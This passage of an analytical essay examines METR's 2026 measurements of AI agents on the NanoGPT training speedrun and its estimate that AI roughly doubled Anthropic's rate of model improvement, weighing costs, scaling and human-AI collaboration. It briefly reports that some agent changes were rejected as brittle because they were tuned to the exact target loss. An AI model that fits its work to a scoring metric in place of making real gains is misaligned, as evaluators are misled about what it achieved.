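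If that is how METR calculated it, the figure is an extrapolation. The run shows only that, when its budget ran out, Opus 4.8 would still have been ahead of human labour that improved the record by 1 percent for $10,000. Opus 4.8 might have found more improvements with a larger budget, so it would be safer to report a horizon of more than $10,000. Evaluators will face this problem more often as agents improve, because measuring a longer horizon takes a more expensive run.

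The table also shows that the agents' progress slowed quickly. Opus 4.8 had improved by 1.32 percent after spending $3,300, and the remaining $6,700 or so added less than 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gained about 0.02 percentage points between $2,300 and $9,400 of spending. At METR's rate, $6,700 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 2.7 percent.

The apple-picking model predicts this for agents near the limit of their reach. METR also describes the newer models' progress as roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of the budget adds about the same improvement. That description fits the early part of the runs better than the end. Opus 4.8 gained about 0.25 points per doubling between $120 and $3,300, but only about 0.1 points per doubling after that.

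### Would a better harness help?

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its harness, which gave agents constant access to 32 processors and little reason to use them sparingly. METR expects a better harness to make the same progress cheaper, but doubts the savings would change the horizons much.

The figures for Opus 4.8 support this. If a better harness had halved all its costs, the model would have reached an improvement of 1.32 percent for $1,650 instead of $3,300. But its final improvement would still have been about 1.5 percent, which people can match for $3,750, so its horizon could have increased by no more than $450.

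To a company paying for the work, halving the cost would matter much more. At $1,650, Opus 4.8 would have done work that costs $3,300 in human labour, saving $1,650. With the original harness, it saved nothing at that level of improvement. The expenditure horizon barely changes here because it depends little on how much an agent spends to reach its limit. The cost saving would show the change, so evaluators should report it as well, even if it is harder to estimate.

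The agents' curve includes the cost of their processors, while the human curve includes only labour. The two contributors METR interviewed spent roughly $200 on computing for each 1 percent improvement. Adding this would raise the human cost to about $2,700 and Opus 4.8's horizon to about $3,600, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the hours.

People and agents differed more in how they used their processors. One contributor started with a free processor on Google's Colab service and mostly ran experiments one at a time to save money. The other usually worked on a single H100. Neither would have tested ideas the way METR's agents did with 32 processors. An agent with the same tight budget might plan its experiments more carefully, or it might find fewer improvements because it depends on trying so many ideas.

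All six runs were also on a single problem. In the apple-picking model, λ can vary between problems, so an agent with a $3,300 horizon on the speedrun could have a much longer or shorter one on another. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents can achieve more in work such as improving prompts and harnesses, where ideas are cheap to test, than in training large models, where each test is slow and expensive. Measuring horizons on more problems would require a separate human effort curve for each.

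### Newer models

METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, whose improvements should affect the horizon, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The article also cites Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26 percent fewer steps. That kind of efficiency alone would make little difference on METR's curves. A model has to find improvements that earlier models couldn't, and Fable 5's steady progress over more than a week on the optimizer track suggests that newer models can.

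In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a constrained version of the speedrun called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The constraints may make the task harder or easier for people, so METR would need a new estimate of the human cost to calculate an expenditure horizon for it. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter publications, includes no horizons for newer models up to mid-November 2026. The best published figure is therefore still $3,300 for Opus 4.8, although several newer models are stronger.

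### People who use agents

Companies can combine people and agents, since most researchers can use an agent as they work. METR would like to add a hybrid curve to its graph, showing what people achieve with an agent's help for the same total budget. People who used the agent only where it helped should do at least as well as either people or agents alone. In practice they may not, and METR cites an earlier study in which people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

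METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot experiment that measured part of such a curve. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

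This suggests that a better model can save a researcher several hours on one task, even when people still do part of the work. But everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with working alone. To calculate a hybrid expenditure horizon, METR would need a group without AI and would have to add the cost of the models and experiments to the cost of people's time.

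## What does success on a historical challenge say about real research?

Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in METR's July test, matched about 22 hours of human work on the speedrun. Whether it could match 22 hours of human work in other research depends on whether its improvements would help larger models, how closely the speedrun resembles that research, and whether 22 hours of work by a crowd of volunteers is equivalent to 22 hours by one expert.

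### From a small model to a large one

A speedrun entry that runs for 81.2 seconds on eight H100s uses about 0.18 processor-hours. A company that trained a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would use 216 million, or 1.2 billion times as much. No company can test hundreds of ideas at that scale, so researchers try them on small models first and hope that the gains carry over.

The gains from Muon, an optimizer that debuted in the speedrun, carried over to much larger models. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's original model. People can therefore make important discoveries on a tiny model, but one success among 82 records doesn't tell us how often they do. The size of Muon's speedup also didn't distinguish it from the other records, since moving the code to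 FlexAttention saved a larger share of the training time.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect less from most records. They found that the largest gains in training efficiency come from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla results on how to divide computing between a larger model and more training text. The speedrun's starting code already used a transformer, and a method that helps only large models can't set a record there.

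Suppose method A makes the small model train 1.10 times as fast, but this factor shrinks by 2 percent with every tenfold increase in computing. Method B starts at only 1.02, but its factor grows by 5 percent each time. After nine tenfold increases, the factors are:

A: 1.10 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.92

B: 1.02 × 1.05⁹ ≈ 1.58

On the speedrun, A's gain is five times as large as B's, so an agent that found A would score much higher than one that found B. On the large model, however, A slows training, while B cuts training time by more than a third.

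Some of the agents' changes are clearly specific to the small model. The ones that the speedrun's maintainer rejected as brittle depended on the exact target loss, so they would be useless elsewhere. GPT-5.5's faster data loading could help other projects, if they don't already have something similar. Brunborg's 6.7-second record is harder to judge. A larger model has more capacity to learn by itself which tokens tend to follow short sequences, so the hints from the lookup table would probably help it less.

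Evaluators could rerun an agent's changes on models of several sizes to see whether the gains grow or shrink. The speedrun's medium track is a convenient place to start, but its original model is less than three times as large as the main track's, which is too small a difference to distinguish methods like A and B.

### One part of the job

The speedrun covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. AI developers also prepare data, train models further for particular skills, build evaluations and make finished models cheaper to run. If an agent speeds up only one of these activities, the total gain depends on how much of the work that activity makes up:

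overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the activity's share of the working time and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If pretraining research takes 20 percent of the time and an agent makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.22 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast agent would raise this only to 1.25. The formula assumes that nobody reorganises the work to make more use of the fast part, but a company surely would. METR considers it an open question how gains in pretraining combine with the rest of AI development.

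Agents may also be much weaker at other parts of research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The differences are larger outside programming. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

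An agent on the speedrun also doesn't have to choose the problem. Jordan had already decided that training time was worth reducing, and the organisers had set a target loss and written rules against meaningless wins. In most research, researchers have to make those decisions themselves, and a bad one can waste the work that follows.

In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 did well on tasks where these decisions had already been made, but badly when it had to make them itself. It solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.1,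 on the speedrun and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

### Work without a score

On the speedrun, an agent knows within about 80 seconds whether a run has reached the target. One machine can do more than 1,000 runs a day, and METR gave each agent four machines. A researcher who picks a direction for a team may wait months to find out whether it was a good choice. GPT-5.5 tried hundreds of small variations on the speedrun, which would be impossible if each result took that long.

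Developers also rely on quick feedback to train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, this method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Models may therefore be best at the kind of work that is easiest to turn into a contest.

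METR tested this in November. Along with a new set of longer tasks, the report by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. This is close to what Jordan did in setting up the speedrun, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

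Models appeared to improve at evaluation design. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. This rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but the bar may represent competent work, which can still fall short of anything METR would want to run. METR had few tasks of this kind, and most of its human completion times were estimates, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how quickly models will improve.

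Data from inside AI companies also suggest that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to real work. Faisal reports a comparison by Naam in which agents at OpenAI succeeded 80 percent of the time on real work that takes people about 16 minutes, while agents at Google reached that rate on work that takes people nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Naam's conversion between measures may exaggerate the gap, but it is less likely to explain the slow growth in OpenAI's figure.

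### A crowd and a single expert

METR estimates that 38 people put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun over almost two years. One person working 40 hours a week would take about 41 weeks to work that many hours. But in that time, one expert could get much further than the group did, or not nearly as far.

A single expert would have to learn the code only once. If all 38 contributors had needed about 70 hours for a first record, as one of METR's interviewees did, those records alone would have taken 2,660 hours, more than METR's estimate for the entire contest.

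People working at the same time may also duplicate each other's work. If the exponent of 0.392 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess program Stockfish also applied to the speedrun, ten people would make progress 10^0.392, or about 2.5, times as fast as one. In a month, they would do the equivalent of two and a half months of one person's work. One person working the same total hours over ten months would get about four times as far as the group did, as long as the problem didn't become harder along the way.

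A crowd has more kinds of ideas, however. One of METR's interviewees rarely read papers and looked for oddities in the model's weights, such as one that had gone to zero. The other read widely and preferred ideas with a theoretical justification. Contributors also helped each other, and one record included a round of tuning that another contributor had suggested. An expert working alone for 41 weeks would probably run out of ideas sooner. The volunteers also worked over two years, so they could use new tools and papers as they came out, which an agent can't do in a five-day run.

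The 22-hour figure understates Opus 4.8's result in one way and overstates it in another. An engineer new to the contest would probably still be learning the code after 22 hours, so matching experienced contributors is more impressive than it sounds. But METR calculated its rate by averaging over many separate successes, so an agent can match it on a few small improvements without developing one difficult idea over a long period.

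Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a related distinction between making researchers faster and adding more of them. Ten researchers don't produce ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. If AI makes a researcher ten times as productive, Cotra argues, it is more like giving that person ten days for every day outside. By this reasoning, a company might not get the same benefit by hiring ten times as many people or running ten times as many agents.

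### Leaving people out of the test

In all these comparisons, the agent works alone or nearly alone. In a company, a researcher can make the decisions that agents are bad at and leave the rest to the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), for example, reports that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

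Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours: 10 to choose experiments and interpret the results, and 30 to write code and run the experiments. An agent that can't choose experiments or interpret results fails the project and scores zero on a test of autonomous work. But if it reduces the other 30 hours to 3 hours of supervision, the researcher finishes in 13 hours, about three times as fast. If the researcher instead spends 30 hours correcting the agent's work, the agent saves no time.

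Companies have tried to measure this by asking their staff. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives self-reported estimates of about a fourfold gain in productivity, while an earlier METR survey found about a twofold gain. Both documents advise caution. Anthropic also reported that Mythos increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

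In May, METR (2026) criticized one such survey of staff, which Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. An agent's failure to complete a whole project alone is little evidence of whether it can speed up research.

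### Two findings from METR

Two conclusions METR reached in 2026 seem hard to reconcile. In July, it judged that autonomous agents had so far barely affected progress in the speedrun. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Agents alone | Anthropic's staff with AI |
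| What METR measured | Cuts in speedrun training time | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| What METR compared it with | The human cost of the same improvement | Growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Scale | Up to $10,000 per run | Research across a whole company |
| Main result | At best, training about 1.5 percent faster | Progress about twice as fast |

For the November study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

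The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

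A single jump can also look like faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could support a jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. Progress still speeds up considerably in dprkay's version, so the size of the acceleration is less certain than whether it happened.

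### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Benchmark scores show how quickly models improved, but not why. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the increase over the old rate, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

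Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which relied on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

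Readers can see the AECI estimates and debate how to fit a line through them. However, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for that part of the finding.

Cotra has estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the rate of progress. A model's capabilities depend on computing as well as on better algorithms. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important:

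rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing for experiments stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the desired speedup, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times, but self-reports are weak evidence.

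The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. Under that assumption, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take only 3.7 times as much. AI may therefore be helping researchers much less than tenfold, even if capabilities are advancing twice as fast.

### Why both findings can hold

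METR's July test left out the people who direct agents, choose problems for them and discard their bad ideas. METR said at the time that agents might still greatly increase what people achieve. The November assessment measured the progress of a company where people and agents work together, so it would include those gains even if no agent could complete a project alone.

Anthropic also had stronger models by the autumn. METR compared the earlier rate of progress with the rate over a full year that began well before the July test. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so most of AI's contribution may have come later, from newer models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and published the results in November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and one of the main reasons was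 the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's constrained version of the contest. If METR repeated the July test with this model, the result would probably be better.

The agents in July also had a particularly difficult starting point, because contributors had already improved the code 77 times, in a few cases with AI systems, and most of the remaining gains were small. A company works on many problems at once, some of them new, and can direct its agents to wherever easy improvements remain. It can also spend far more than METR, whose agents cost about $2,000 a day, including processors. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

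The November finding has some of the same limits as the speedrun. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts that it extends to more complex real-world work. Anthropic could be making much faster progress on benchmarks while its models remain poor at deciding what to study. Consistent with this, METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, despite the model's strong result on the constrained speedrun.
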